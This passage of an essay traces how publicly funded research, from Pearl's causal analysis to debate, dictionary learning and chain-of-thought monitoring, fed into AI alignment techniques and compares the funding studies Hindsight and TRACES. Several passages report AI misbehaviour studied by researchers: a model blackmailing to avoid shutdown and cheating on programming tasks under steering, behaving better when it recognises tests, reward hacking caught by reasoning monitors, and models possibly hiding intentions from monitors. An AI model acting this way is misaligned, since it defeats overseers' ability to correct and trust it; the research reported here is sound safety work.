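Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the direct effect plus the amount lost when M goes back to its old value, and all three rows satisfy this. Patching M into the first prompt tests whether M is enough to change the answer, while setting M back in the second prompt tests whether the answer there depends on M. A researcher who runs only one of these tests can miss an important neuron.

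Backup routes do occur in language models. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, studied how a small version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found components that copy the name "Mary" to the output, and others that do the copying when the researchers disable the first set.

Jesse Vig, Sebastian Gehrmann and colleagues applied Pearl's definitions to language models in 2020, in a study of gender bias in GPT-2. They gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. To measure the total effect, they replaced "nurse" with "man". To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave one neuron the activation it has for "man". The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. Vig and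 colleagues used Pearl's formula and cited his 2001 paper for the definitions. Their study came 19 years after that paper and 100 years after Wright's.

### Where a fact is, and where to edit it

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used a variant called causal tracing in 2022 to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, recalls facts. They used 1,000 statements that the model completed correctly, such as one placing the Space Needle in Seattle, and ran each under three conditions:

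1. In the clean run, the model read the statement normally, and they saved all its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject ("The Space Needle"), so the model often lost the answer.
3. In the restored runs, they kept the noise but put back one saved value at a time.

The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single layer's state at the last piece of the subject's name, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. The modules that process each word separately contributed up to 6.6 points there, while the attention modules, which move information between words, contributed 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the word-by-word modules in the middle layers store facts about the subject. They then developed a way to change a fact by editing one of these modules, for example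 to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

Neighbouring layers pass the same information along, so adding up their separate effects would count it several times. Noise can also push a network into states it never reaches on ordinary text. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found in 2023 that swapping in another real subject, instead of adding noise, sometimes identifies different components.

Also in 2023, Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues tested whether causal tracing helps identify which layer to edit. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer and how well an edit at that layer worked. The choice of layer explained nearly all the variation in success, and adding the tracing results hardly improved the prediction. They could often change a fact by editing a layer where tracing had found little effect.

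This makes sense because tracing measures which route the information takes in the original network, while someone editing the network only needs a place to insert a stronger signal. In the linear example, adding to either route can raise Y by 1, whatever each one carried before. Tracing may still be right about where information flows, but the result weakens the case for using it to guide repairs, which was a large part of its appeal for safety.

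### Testing a whole explanation

Patching one neuron at a time does not explain what a network is doing. In 2021, Atticus Geiger, Hanson Lu and colleagues at Stanford proposed a test based on causal abstraction, the idea that a simple algorithm can describe a complicated system if interventions on both have matching effects.

Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a network adds three numbers by first computing the sum of the first two, S, and that a certain group of neurons holds S. The researcher runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6, where S is 9, and copies that group's activations into a run on 1 + 2 + 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. Any other answer counts against it. Using such tests, Geiger and colleagues found that a language model trained on logical inference had partly learned the structure of a logician's solution, while a simpler network had not.

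Redwood Research's Lawrence Chan and colleagues published a related method, causal scrubbing, in 2022. The researcher proposes an explanation of the network that specifies which features of the input each component depends on. An algorithm then replaces each component's activation with one from a different input that shares those features. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before, so a collapse in performance means the explanation left out something important. A vague explanation can still pass, because claiming that a component depends on the whole input allows no replacements.

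Causal abstraction has a similar weakness. In 2025 Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the researcher may use an arbitrarily complicated rule to read the algorithm's variables from the neurons. In one experiment they got a perfect match for a language model that had random weights and could not do the task. Most researchers allow only linear rules, which avoids this problem but assumes that networks store information linearly. So a successful test supports an explanation only to the extent that the rule is simple.

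Developers of large models now use interventions to study them too. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They first used dictionary learning, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can often recognise. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", which is good evidence that it works out the state as a separate step. They said their methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

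Some recent experiments deal with alignment directly. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic weakened the internal patterns that accompany the model's recognition that it is being tested. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases, so the model's good behaviour in tests probably depended partly on recognising them. In April 2026 Anthropic researchers strengthened patterns associated with desperation in the same model. This made it more likely to blackmail someone to avoid shutdown in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve. A correlation would have been much weaker evidence that these patterns affect behaviour, since the wording of the scenario could have caused both the patterns and the bad behaviour.

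The funding for this lineage is well documented from the 1990s onwards, and some of the last step was public too.

| Work | Date | Who paid | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path analysis | 1918–1921 | US Department of Agriculture | Wright's employer |
| Potential outcomes | 1923, 1974 | Unclear | Rubin worked for a private testing organisation |
| Causal graphs from data | 1993 | NSF, two Navy research bodies and the Guggenheim Foundation | Acknowledgement |
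| Interventions on graphs | 1995 | Air Force and NSF | Acknowledgement |
| Direct and indirect effects | 2001 | NSF, Navy and Air Force | Acknowledgement |
| Causal tracing | 2022 | Open Philanthropy, DARPA and the Israel Science Foundation, among others | Acknowledgement |
| Causal scrubbing | 2022 | Redwood Research | Its developers' employer |

### Diagrams of an agent's incentives

Causal graphs have a second use in alignment, which requires no access to a network's internals. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used these graphs to work out which variables a system would benefit from influencing. Their causal influence diagrams contain ordinary variables, a decision that the system makes, and a goal that it maximises.

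One of their examples is a system that chooses which posts to show someone. The diagram has five points: the user's original opinions, the system's estimate of those opinions, the posts it shows (the decision), the user's opinions afterwards, and clicks (the goal). The arrows are:

- original opinions → estimate → posts
- original opinions → later opinions
- posts → clicks
- posts → later opinions → clicks

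In the diagram, arrows lead from the decision to the goal by two routes. The designers wanted the direct one, from posts to clicks, since people click on posts that interest them. The other runs through the user's later opinions, so the system can also get clicks by changing what the user believes. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, and it can arise for any variable on a route from the decision to the goal. The estimate's arrow points into the decision, so the estimate is not on such a route, and the system has an incentive to use it but not to change it.

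Suppose a calm post gets 5 clicks and doesn't change the user's opinions. An inflammatory post gets 4 clicks but makes the user angrier, which brings 3 more. Switching from the calm post to the inflammatory one has a direct effect of −1 and an indirect effect of 3, for a total of 2, so a system that maximises clicks will choose the inflammatory one. Everitt and colleagues point out that the incentive they define corresponds to Pearl's natural indirect effect, measured from the decision to the goal through the variable in question.

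Their remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that the original estimate predicts, which removes the arrow from later opinions to the goal. The inflammatory post is now worth 4 and the calm one 5. The system may still change people's opinions by accident, but it gains nothing by doing so. In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalised this by training a system only on effects that travel along approved routes, using the route-by-route effects from Pearl's 2001 paper.

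This conclusion depends on the diagram, as Cox and Wermuth said of Pearl's conclusions. If the system updates its estimate every week from new clicks, the diagram has an arrow from opinions at the end of this week to next week's estimate, and another from that estimate to next week's reward. A system trained to maximise its reward over many weeks then has an incentive to change opinions again, even though the reward formula is the same. To remove the incentive, the designers would have to keep the original estimate or train the system on each week's reward separately.

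## What the histories share, and cases that do not fit

Path analysis took 100 years to reach an alignment technique, and min-max training took seven. The table compares the six histories. Each row starts with a result that was publicly funded, or probably was, and that has some connection to a later alignment technique, though it is not always the earliest such result. For example, the Air Force also paid for dynamic programming and the simplex method, and the second table shows the longer lags measured from them.

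| History | Publicly funded starting point | Payer | Original purpose | First use in alignment | Lag in years | Who took the last step | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Pole balancing, 1983 | US Air Force | Testing a theory of the brain | Agents trained on human choices, 2017 | 34 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Same method |
| Preference learning | Bradley–Terry model, 1952 | US Department of Agriculture, very probably | Taste tests | The same work, 2017 | 65 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Same formula, cited |
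| Inverse reinforcement learning | Simple inverse problems, 1963 | US Air Force through RAND, probably | Automatic control | Assistance game, 2016 | 53 | Berkeley | Resemblance |
| Formal verification | Davis and Putnam's procedure, 1960 | US Air Force | Proving theorems by computer | Reluplex, 2017 | 57 | Stanford, partly with Intel's money | Same method |
| Adversarial robustness | Min-max training, 2017 | NSF, in part | Protecting image classifiers | Training of language models, 2024 | 7 | Mostly universities | Same formula |
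| Causal inference | Path analysis, 1920 | US Department of Agriculture | Explaining coat colour | Study of bias in GPT-2, 2020 | 100 | Universities and a company | Citation; same formula from 2001 |

The six cases are not independent, because reinforcement learning and preference learning reached alignment in the same project. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is linked to that project by citation. Christiano and colleagues cite Ng and Russell and describe their own method as an assistance game in which the person can act only by stating preferences, but they did not use an IRL algorithm.

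The link is weakest in the IRL row. The 1963 RAND memorandum and Berkeley's assistance game both concern inferring a goal from behaviour, but no other connection between them is on record. The documented line of work starts with Ng and Russell in 2000, and it's unclear who funded them.

### Other starting points

Each lag depends heavily on where the count begins. The lags below are counted from other starting points that a historian could reasonably defend, though some, such as Thurstone's and Wald's work, have no documented public funding.

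| History | Lag in the first table | From an earlier start | From a later start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 34 | 58–67 (dynamic programming, 1950s) | 19 (Sutton and Barto's textbook, 1998) |
| Preference learning | 65 | 90 (Thurstone, 1927) | 5 (Wilson's comparisons of short clips, 2012) |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 53 | – | 16 (Ng and Russell, 2000) |
| Formal verification | 57 | 70 (simplex method, 1947) | 55 (the improved procedure, 1962) |
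| Adversarial robustness | 7 | 85 (Wald, 1939) | – |
| Causal inference | 100 | – | 19 (Pearl's direct and indirect effects, 2001) |

The median lag in the first table is 55 years. It falls to about 18 years with the later starting points and rises to about 78 with the earlier ones, so anyone quoting a typical lag should say how they chose the starting points.

All six techniques entered alignment research between 2016 and 2024, when researchers first had systems capable enough to make alignment a practical problem, but their starting points are spread over 97 years. The lag therefore mostly measures how old an idea was when researchers needed it, and gives little information about how long the idea took to become usable.

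When the lag is long, it can also be easy to miss public money spent near the end of it. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with trust region policy optimisation, the forerunner of PPO. John Schulman and colleagues had published it from Berkeley two years earlier, and their acknowledgements list the Office of Naval Research, DARPA and the Army Research Office.

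### What the six have in common

In most of the histories, the researchers were studying neurons, pork, control systems or guinea pigs, not how to make AI systems behave as intended. Formal verification fits less well. Davis and Putnam wanted to prove theorems, but Floyd and Hoare wanted to show that programs do what their programmers intend, which is close to the aim of alignment. Robustness research doesn't fit at all, since Mądry's group already wanted learning systems that hold up against an attacker. In those cases, the purpose stayed much the same and researchers applied the method to a different kind of system.

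People also often say that old methods had to wait for computing power and data. Reinforcement learning is the clearest example. Alan Turing proposed machines that learn from experience in the mid-20th century, and according to Axios, Sutton said it took decades for computers to become powerful enough to test the idea. Preference learning then had to wait for better reinforcement learning and large neural networks.

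The claim is weaker for the other histories. Assistance games have lacked efficient algorithms as well as computing power. Reluplex needed a new way of handling ReLU neurons. Activation patching takes little computing by modern standards, and Pearl's definitions were ready in 2001, but there was no language model worth patching then. All six histories depended on progress elsewhere, though not always in hardware.

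Private laboratories clearly took the last step in only two rows, and both involve the same paper. Berkeley researchers proposed the assistance game, and a Stanford group partly funded by companies built Reluplex. Stanford researchers also introduced direct preference optimisation and acknowledged a Navy grant.

Companies matter much more in turning a technique into part of a product, and their research gets more attention. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six leading American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The universities produced 795 papers on safety and reliability, and the companies produced 383, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Safety and reliability papers made up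 about 18% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 13% of the universities'. These figures are only a rough guide, because the study used a language model to decide which papers counted, and citations measure attention rather than usefulness.

Staffing estimates fit the same pattern. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models through their training, mostly at companies and with company funding. It estimates that 10 to 50 people work on removing dangerous knowledge from models, an area whose funders include the British and Canadian AI safety institutes. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

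### Strong links and actual use

A strong historical link does not mean that developers use the technique. Reinforcement learning, preference learning and formal verification all have strong links. The first two are standard in training chatbots, but formal verification's successes are in ordinary software and small neural networks.

Researchers use activation patching as a working tool. Min-max training is somewhere between research and practice. Language-model developers routinely train against attacks that succeeded, but few have published evidence that they apply Mądry's min-max formula to released models. Assistance games are still a proposal.

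The record would look much more impressive if it included only techniques used in chatbots, and much less impressive if it included only those with a mathematical guarantee. The two lineages that reached chatbots led to methods that train a system towards a measured score. Those intended to provide assurance, through a proof or a machine that defers to people, mostly have not reached chatbots.

### The people whom grants trained

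Grants also pay for training, and the people trained can use their skills in work that no chain of citations connects to the grant. Barto writes in Communications of the ACM that the Air Force project hired him as a postdoctoral researcher in 1977. It then paid Sutton and Anderson as graduate research assistants, and NSF grants supported them later. They spent nearly all their time on research, a freedom Barto missed after he joined the faculty.

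McKeown makes a broader claim about language processing in Communications of the ACM, calling the students NSF supported "perhaps NSF's most important legacy". She has benefited from NSF funding, and her article appeared in an issue meant to support the agency's budget. The claim is still plausible, because companies can read published research without having funded it, but they have to hire people who know how to do the work.

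For the people who wrote the main alignment papers, the evidence is patchy. Acknowledgements normally show who paid for a project and only sometimes who paid for its authors' training. Some cases are clear:

- Dylan Hadfield-Menell held an NSF graduate fellowship while he worked on the assistance game, and DARPA also funded that paper.
- Two of the researchers on the Minecraft assistant, Cassidy Laidlaw and Eli Bronstein, also held public fellowships.
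- Shane Legg, who helped to write the 2017 paper on human preferences, did doctoral research in Switzerland with a grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation.

Schulman is a less certain case because the military grants that supported his doctoral research may not have paid his stipend. He then led the development of PPO at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the debate proposal described below, held a doctoral fellowship from the Hertz Foundation, a private charity.

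The record therefore shows that public training money reached some of the people who built alignment techniques. It can't show what share of them received such money, because some grants may have gone unacknowledged. People also change subjects. Legg's doctoral work was about defining machine intelligence, so his fellowship is evidence that public money helped train him, not that it paid for an early version of RLHF.

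### Debate and interactive proofs

Some alignment methods have histories that differ from all six. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue about a question before a human judge, who decides which gave the most true, useful information. Each system is trying to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's errors.

The researchers were concerned with tasks too hard for people to check. If people can do a task, a system can learn from their examples. If they can only recognise a good result, as with the simulated backflip, the system can learn from their comparisons of results. If the result is too complicated for them to judge, a rival system could help them find its flaws.

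For example, suppose Alice claims in a debate that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six.

1. Alice has to split her claim between the two halves of the range. She gives 4 for the numbers up to 8, which is right, and 3 for 9 to 16, which is wrong.
2. Bob challenges the second half. Alice gives 2 for 9 to 12 and 1 for 13 to 16.
3. Bob challenges 9 to 12. Alice gives 1 for 9 and 10 together and 1 for 11 and 12.
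4. Bob challenges the pair 9 and 10, and Alice has to name a prime. She says 9.

The judge only has to notice that 9 is 3 × 3. For a range of a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 splits instead of a billion checks. Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

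Their experiment was much simpler. They showed two programs a handwritten digit, and the programs took turns revealing single pixels to a small neural network that acted as judge. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from the debate. That second figure is for debates in which the program arguing for a false digit had to choose it at the start. When it could switch digits, accuracy was 74.4%. Because the judge was a program and the debaters could not fake evidence, the experiment shows little about whether people would reach the truth in a verbal argument.

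People often trace debate to interactive proofs, which let a verifier with little computing power check a claim by questioning a powerful but untrusted prover. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), first submitted in 1985, introduced them. In one of its examples, the prover claims that no square leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The squares of the numbers from 1 to 6 leave remainders of 1, 2 or 4. To test the claim, the verifier secretly flips a coin, squares a random number from 1 to 6 and, on tails, also multiplies the result by 3. She divides by 7 and sends the prover the remainder, and the prover has to say how the coin landed.

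If the claim is true, this is easy, because tails always gives 3, 5 or 6. If the prover had made the same claim about 2, which is a square, both sides of the coin would give 1, 2 or 4, and the prover could only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The verifier could check the claim herself with 7, but nobody knows a quick way to do so for very large numbers whose factors are unknown.

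Public money clearly supported "The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems" (1985), whose first page credits two NSF grants and one from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. The main motivation for the research was cryptography. The proposal to use debate for AI alignment came 33 years later, in 2018.

The link between debate and interactive proofs is looser than it seems, however. Irving and colleagues cite a textbook result about two-player games with alternating moves for their theorem, and they cite no papers on interactive proofs. Five years later, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites such work and presents debate as an example of a general correspondence between training methods and interactive proofs. It also cites a much closer ancestor of debate, a 1997 paper by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian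 in which two provers compete to convince a verifier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the famous theorems do not carry over directly, because they require a mathematically exact task and are false in general when a computation can consult a black box, such as a person's judgement. Making two provers compete avoids this problem. Under the researchers' assumptions, a person needs to judge only a fixed number of steps, however long the reasoning is. For example, a rater could check a few sentences of a long contract. The honest prover also needs only a realistic amount of computing, whereas the original proposal allowed it an unlimited amount. The models must still be able to write out reasoning that a careful person could check, given enough time.

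*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which researchers identified in 2020 and which still causes trouble. A dishonest debater produces a flawed argument whose flaw is very hard to find, so the opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge why.

Public funding for debate itself appears after the method was proposed, which reverses the usual order. The proposal came from OpenAI and the 2023 theory from Google DeepMind. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), one researcher acknowledges support from an NSF AI institute, and another acknowledges a grant from Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

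### Dictionary learning and the visual cortex

Dictionary learning, which researchers use to break a network's activity into recognisable features, has a history in neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to explain why certain cells in the brain's visual area respond to short edges at particular angles. They looked for a set of patterns that could be combined, only a few at a time, to reproduce photographs of natural scenes. The patterns their program found resembled the ones those cells respond to.

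In the modern version, the data are a network's activations, written as a list of numbers h. The aim is to find a dictionary D of directions and a code z such that

h ≈ Dz

with most of the entries of z equal to zero. Suppose h is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations could be 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, or simply 5 of the third. The method prefers the second description because it uses one direction instead of two. If the third direction turns out to be active whenever the text is about, say, bridges, the researcher has found a feature that neither of the two numbers would have revealed alone.

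Older methods searched for the best code separately for each h, which would take far too long on the billions of activations in a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to compute the code in one step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a modern algorithm for the old problem.

Olshausen and Field's work is strongly linked to interpretability research. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) cites later work by Olshausen and Field when it adopts the technique. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a newly posted version of Anthropic's 2024 research on Claude 3 Sonnet, says this line of machine learning research began with them. It also notes that Olshausen and Field used neurons as the simple parts that explain an image, whereas interpretability researchers treat a network's neurons as the tangled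 data that needs explaining.

The lag from 1996 to 2023 is 27 years, but the starting date could be set earlier. Engineers were already representing signals as sums of a few dictionary entries by 1993, and *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) counts that work among the things Olshausen and Field built on. Neuroscientists had discussed efficient codes in the brain since 1961. The case would fit the table well if the source of funding were clear, but Olshausen and Field's affiliation with Cornell's psychology department does not by itself establish who paid for the work.

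Dictionary learning would probably have counted as a success in early 2024, but its value for safety is also less certain now. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the largest, reported disappointing results on practical tasks in 2025 and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, according to Arb Research's review. Anthropic continued to use related methods.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring

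Chain-of-thought monitoring has a very short history. In 2022, researchers at Google showed that language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps. In March 2025, OpenAI published an experiment in which a second model read such text to catch reward hacking. The two results came three years apart, and both came from private laboratories.

Psychologists have long asked people to think aloud while solving problems, and in the 1980s Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon worked out when such reports can be trusted. Monitoring a model's written reasoning resembles this work but doesn't depend on its findings. It depends on developers having built models that reason in readable text. Public research contributed to those models, and so indirectly to monitoring, through the reinforcement learning that trains them to reason.

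Monitoring has a short history, but it was easy to try and caught real cheating within months. It may stop working if training teaches models to hide their intentions.

### Public programmes that left little behind

Governments have also spent heavily on AI research that contributed little to alignment, at least by any documented route.

| Programme | Payer | Dates | Cost | Trace in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
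| Fifth Generation | Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry | 1982–1992 | About $400 million | None documented |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | DARPA | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | Resemblance to fine-tuning |
| Logic-based machine ethics | NSF, the US Navy and others | From about 2005 | $7.5 million for one Navy grant | Resemblance to written constitutions |

Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that would reason and understand language. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the machine derives the answers. They designed parallel machines to run such programs quickly, and the prototypes worked. But ordinary workstations had improved so much in the meantime that companies had little reason to buy special machines, and people were not writing the logic programs that would have needed them. When the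 project ended in 1992, the ministry that funded it offered the software free to anyone.

The choice of logic alone does not explain the failure, because formal verification also grew out of logic and some of its most useful tools came out of the same period. The project relied on one kind of machine to achieve general intelligence, while developers of verification tools had a narrower problem and could run their programs on whatever computers came next.

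DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative was partly a response to Japan. According to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, the agency spent an extra $1 billion on computing research over ten years in the hope of achieving machine intelligence. It promised the armed forces a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The programme advanced parallel computing but did not produce general machine intelligence.

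Strategic Computing did support Carnegie Mellon's self-driving van, Navlab, on which Dean Pomerleau tested a small neural network called ALVINN. ALVINN learned to steer first from simulated roads and later by copying a human driver. Fine-tuning a language model on example answers is also learning by imitation, and researchers on imitation learning often cite ALVINN as a pioneer. This resemblance is not enough to establish a link by the standard applied to IRL and RLHF, though a looser standard could move Strategic Computing from the list of failures to the list of successes.

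Machine ethics is the most surprising exception, because its purpose was close to that of alignment. Its researchers wanted machines to follow moral principles, and many proposed writing the principles in formal logic so that a machine could derive which actions were permissible. With NSF support, Michael and Susan Anderson built programs that learned rules from cases judged by ethicists, such as when a robot should tell a doctor that a patient is refusing medicine. In 2014 the Office of Naval Research awarded $7.5 million over five years to a group of universities, including Tufts, Brown and Rensselaer, to study moral reasoning in robots. Tufts researchers demonstrated a small robot that refused an order to walk off the edge of a table until the person giving the order promised to catch it.

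The demonstrations worked in settings where the researchers had defined every relevant term. A rule against causing harm is easy to write in logic, but somebody has to define "harm" so that a machine can recognise it in any situation. The same difficulty limits formal verification. Constitutional AI also gives a system written principles, but they are in ordinary English and a language model interprets them. The model's ability to do this came from pretraining on enormous amounts of text, which no one in machine ethics had in 2005.

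## Whether tracing backwards shows that basic research pays

People usually argue for basic research from its successes, and programmes such as Japan's Fifth Generation rarely come up. Applied to alignment, the argument has four premises:

1. Current alignment techniques depend on certain older results.
2. Patient public funding produced those results.
3. Without that funding, the results would not have arrived in time.
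4. The same kind of funding will meet future safety needs.

If all four hold, a government that wants safe AI should pay for foundations and wait.

### Dependence and patience

Alignment techniques clearly use the older results. For example, reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, and PPO uses Williams's rule. It is harder to show that the techniques need these results, because developers often had another method available. A reward model built on Thurstone's normal curve would rank answers almost identically, and DeepSeek trained R1 without the TD error.

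Public money paid for most of the starting points, but "patient" is a doubtful description of it. Bradley's reports to the Department of Agriculture cover about two years. The Air Force's first contract in Massachusetts ran for three years, and HACMS ran for five. No agency waited 65 years for reward models. The results stayed in journals, at almost no cost, until somebody had a use for them.

The Air Force and NSF supported Barto's group for more than a decade, which is the closest any of the six histories comes to patient funding. The rest of the funding was mostly short grants whose results stayed public, an approach a funder could copy without making a long commitment.

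The claims about timing and the future are harder to test. In the 1960s, two American agencies tried to settle a similar question by tracing inventions back to their sources, and they reached opposite conclusions.

### Project Hindsight

In the mid-1960s the Pentagon had to defend its research budget against several suggestions, including that it could rely on science paid for by NASA and NSF. In July 1965 Harold Brown, its director of research, ordered a study of what the Pentagon's research had been worth. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) gives the full account.

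Teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. In each, they looked for science or technology that earlier equipment for the same job had lacked. They then traced each novelty back to "events", the points where someone had a new idea and tested it. They looked only at work done since the Second World War, and spent about three months on each system. They documented 710 events, and thought a more exhaustive search would have found two to three times as many.

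About 91% of the events were advances in technology, 8.7% were scientific research aimed at a practical need, and two events (0.3%) were undirected science.

Between 1945 and 1963 the Pentagon spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion in the same areas. If all the money had been equally useful to the military, about 40% of the new knowledge would have come from work funded by industry and the other agencies. The teams found that the Pentagon had paid, directly or indirectly, for 95% of it.

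A draft of the first report called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small". After NSF and the White House science office expressed concern, the Pentagon changed the passage to say that research had contributed most when it was oriented towards a goal, but the journal Science still received angry letters. In late 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct relationship to a specific military function. Congress softened the rule a year later. This climate may be why the Air Force's 1977 contract for a study of neuron-like components mentions image understanding and speech recognition.

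The final report was more careful than its reputation suggests. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warned that nobody could validly use the findings to judge the value of science as a whole. It also found that undirected science had helped in ways its count of events did not capture:

- More than nine in ten of the people behind the events had degrees in science or engineering, so they had learned the older science as students.
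- Engineers used instruments that scientists had built for their own research.
- The few scientific results that did reach a weapon were unusually valuable, for example in solid-state electronics.

### TRACES

The National Science Foundation commissioned a reply from the research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The researchers chose five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique for trapping unstable molecules.

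They followed each one back as far as the evidence led, in some cases to the 1850s. The history of ferrites, for instance, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895. They classed about 70% of the key events as "nonmission" research, which they defined as a search for knowledge without special regard for its application. About 20% were research with a mission, and 10% were development.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
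|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Pentagon | NSF |
| Cases | 20 military systems, mostly improved versions of older equipment | 5 new civilian innovations |
| How far back | To 1945 | To the 1850s |
| Where the count stops | Completed system | First introduction |
| Share credited to research with no practical aim | 0.3% | About 70% |

### Why the answers differed

The usual explanation is the time window, since a study that looks back only 20 years can't find research that takes 30 years to become useful. The TRACES data make it possible to check this. Twenty years before the innovation, 70% of the nonmission events had already happened, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Out of every 100 events in TRACES, a 20-year window would therefore keep:

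- 30% of the 70 nonmission events, which is 21
- 62% of the 20 mission-oriented events, which is about 12
- all 10 development events, assuming that none happened earlier

Nonmission research would then account for 21 of 43 events, or about half. So the window explains a fall from 70% to about 50%, but not to 0.3%.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Upgrading an existing missile takes a lot of engineering and little new physics, whereas the electron microscope was a new kind of instrument that grew out of research on how magnetic coils focus electron beams. Hindsight also counted engineering work done after development had started, and this work made up about 60% of the events for the Minuteman II.

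The results also depended on definitions. Each TRACES team classified its own events, with much looser rules than Hindsight's. The Massachusetts project shows how the choice of rules can change a project's classification. A mission agency paid for it to assess a theory that might lead to useful machines, so Hindsight's analysts would probably have called it directed research. Barto calls it "purely curiosity-driven", so the TRACES teams could have called it nonmission.

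Both studies also gave every event the same weight. Karl Kreilkamp, a philosopher who worked at NSF, made this objection to Hindsight in 1971. Counting this way gives the transistor no more credit than a slightly better rocket seal.

Each sponsor got an answer that suited its budget, which doesn't prove that either cheated. The simpler explanation is that each asked about the kind of invention it cared about, and its own kind of research turned out to matter for inventions of that kind.

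Medical researchers had a similar dispute. In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps reported that basic research had produced 62% of the key articles behind major clinical advances, and supporters of basic research cited the figure for decades. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) re-examined the analysis and concluded that it was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

The six alignment histories would look just as different under the two methods. Only one of the six publicly funded starting points, min-max training, came within 20 years of its first use in alignment. A study with Hindsight's window would credit RLHF mostly to recent work on neural networks and reinforcement learning, much of it done in company laboratories, while a study like TRACES would credit it to animal psychology and taste tests.

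### Shares of successes are not success rates

Both studies also began with things that worked, a problem that a longer window would not fix. The Pentagon's researchers themselves said that "only successes were studied".

Suppose a funder makes 1,000 grants, 900 for basic research and 100 for applied research, and ten of them, seven basic and three applied, eventually contribute to a safety technique. Tracing the technique backwards will show that 70% of the contributing grants were for basic research. But only 0.8% of the basic grants contributed, compared with 3% of the applied ones, so an applied grant was almost four times as likely to help. If the funder had made 100 basic grants and 900 applied ones, and the same seven and three had contributed, the traced share would still be 70%, but a basic grant would have been 21 times as likely to help.

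To get from the traced shares to the success rates, one has to divide by the number of grants of each kind:

(success rate of basic ÷ success rate of applied) = (7 ÷ 3) ÷ (900 ÷ 100) = 0.26

For alignment, nobody knows the numbers for the second bracket. They would have to include every public grant in psychology, control theory, statistics and logic that might have led to a safety technique but did not. The large programmes that left little behind are only the famous failures, and historians usually don't write about ordinary grants that lead nowhere.

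Defenders of basic research reply that failures don't matter much if the successes are valuable enough, just as a venture capital fund can lose money on most of its companies and still do well. This is a good reply in principle, but applying it here would require comparing the safety value of RLHF or activation patching with the cost of everything else that governments funded. Nobody has made a credible estimate of either.

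### Studies that start from the grants

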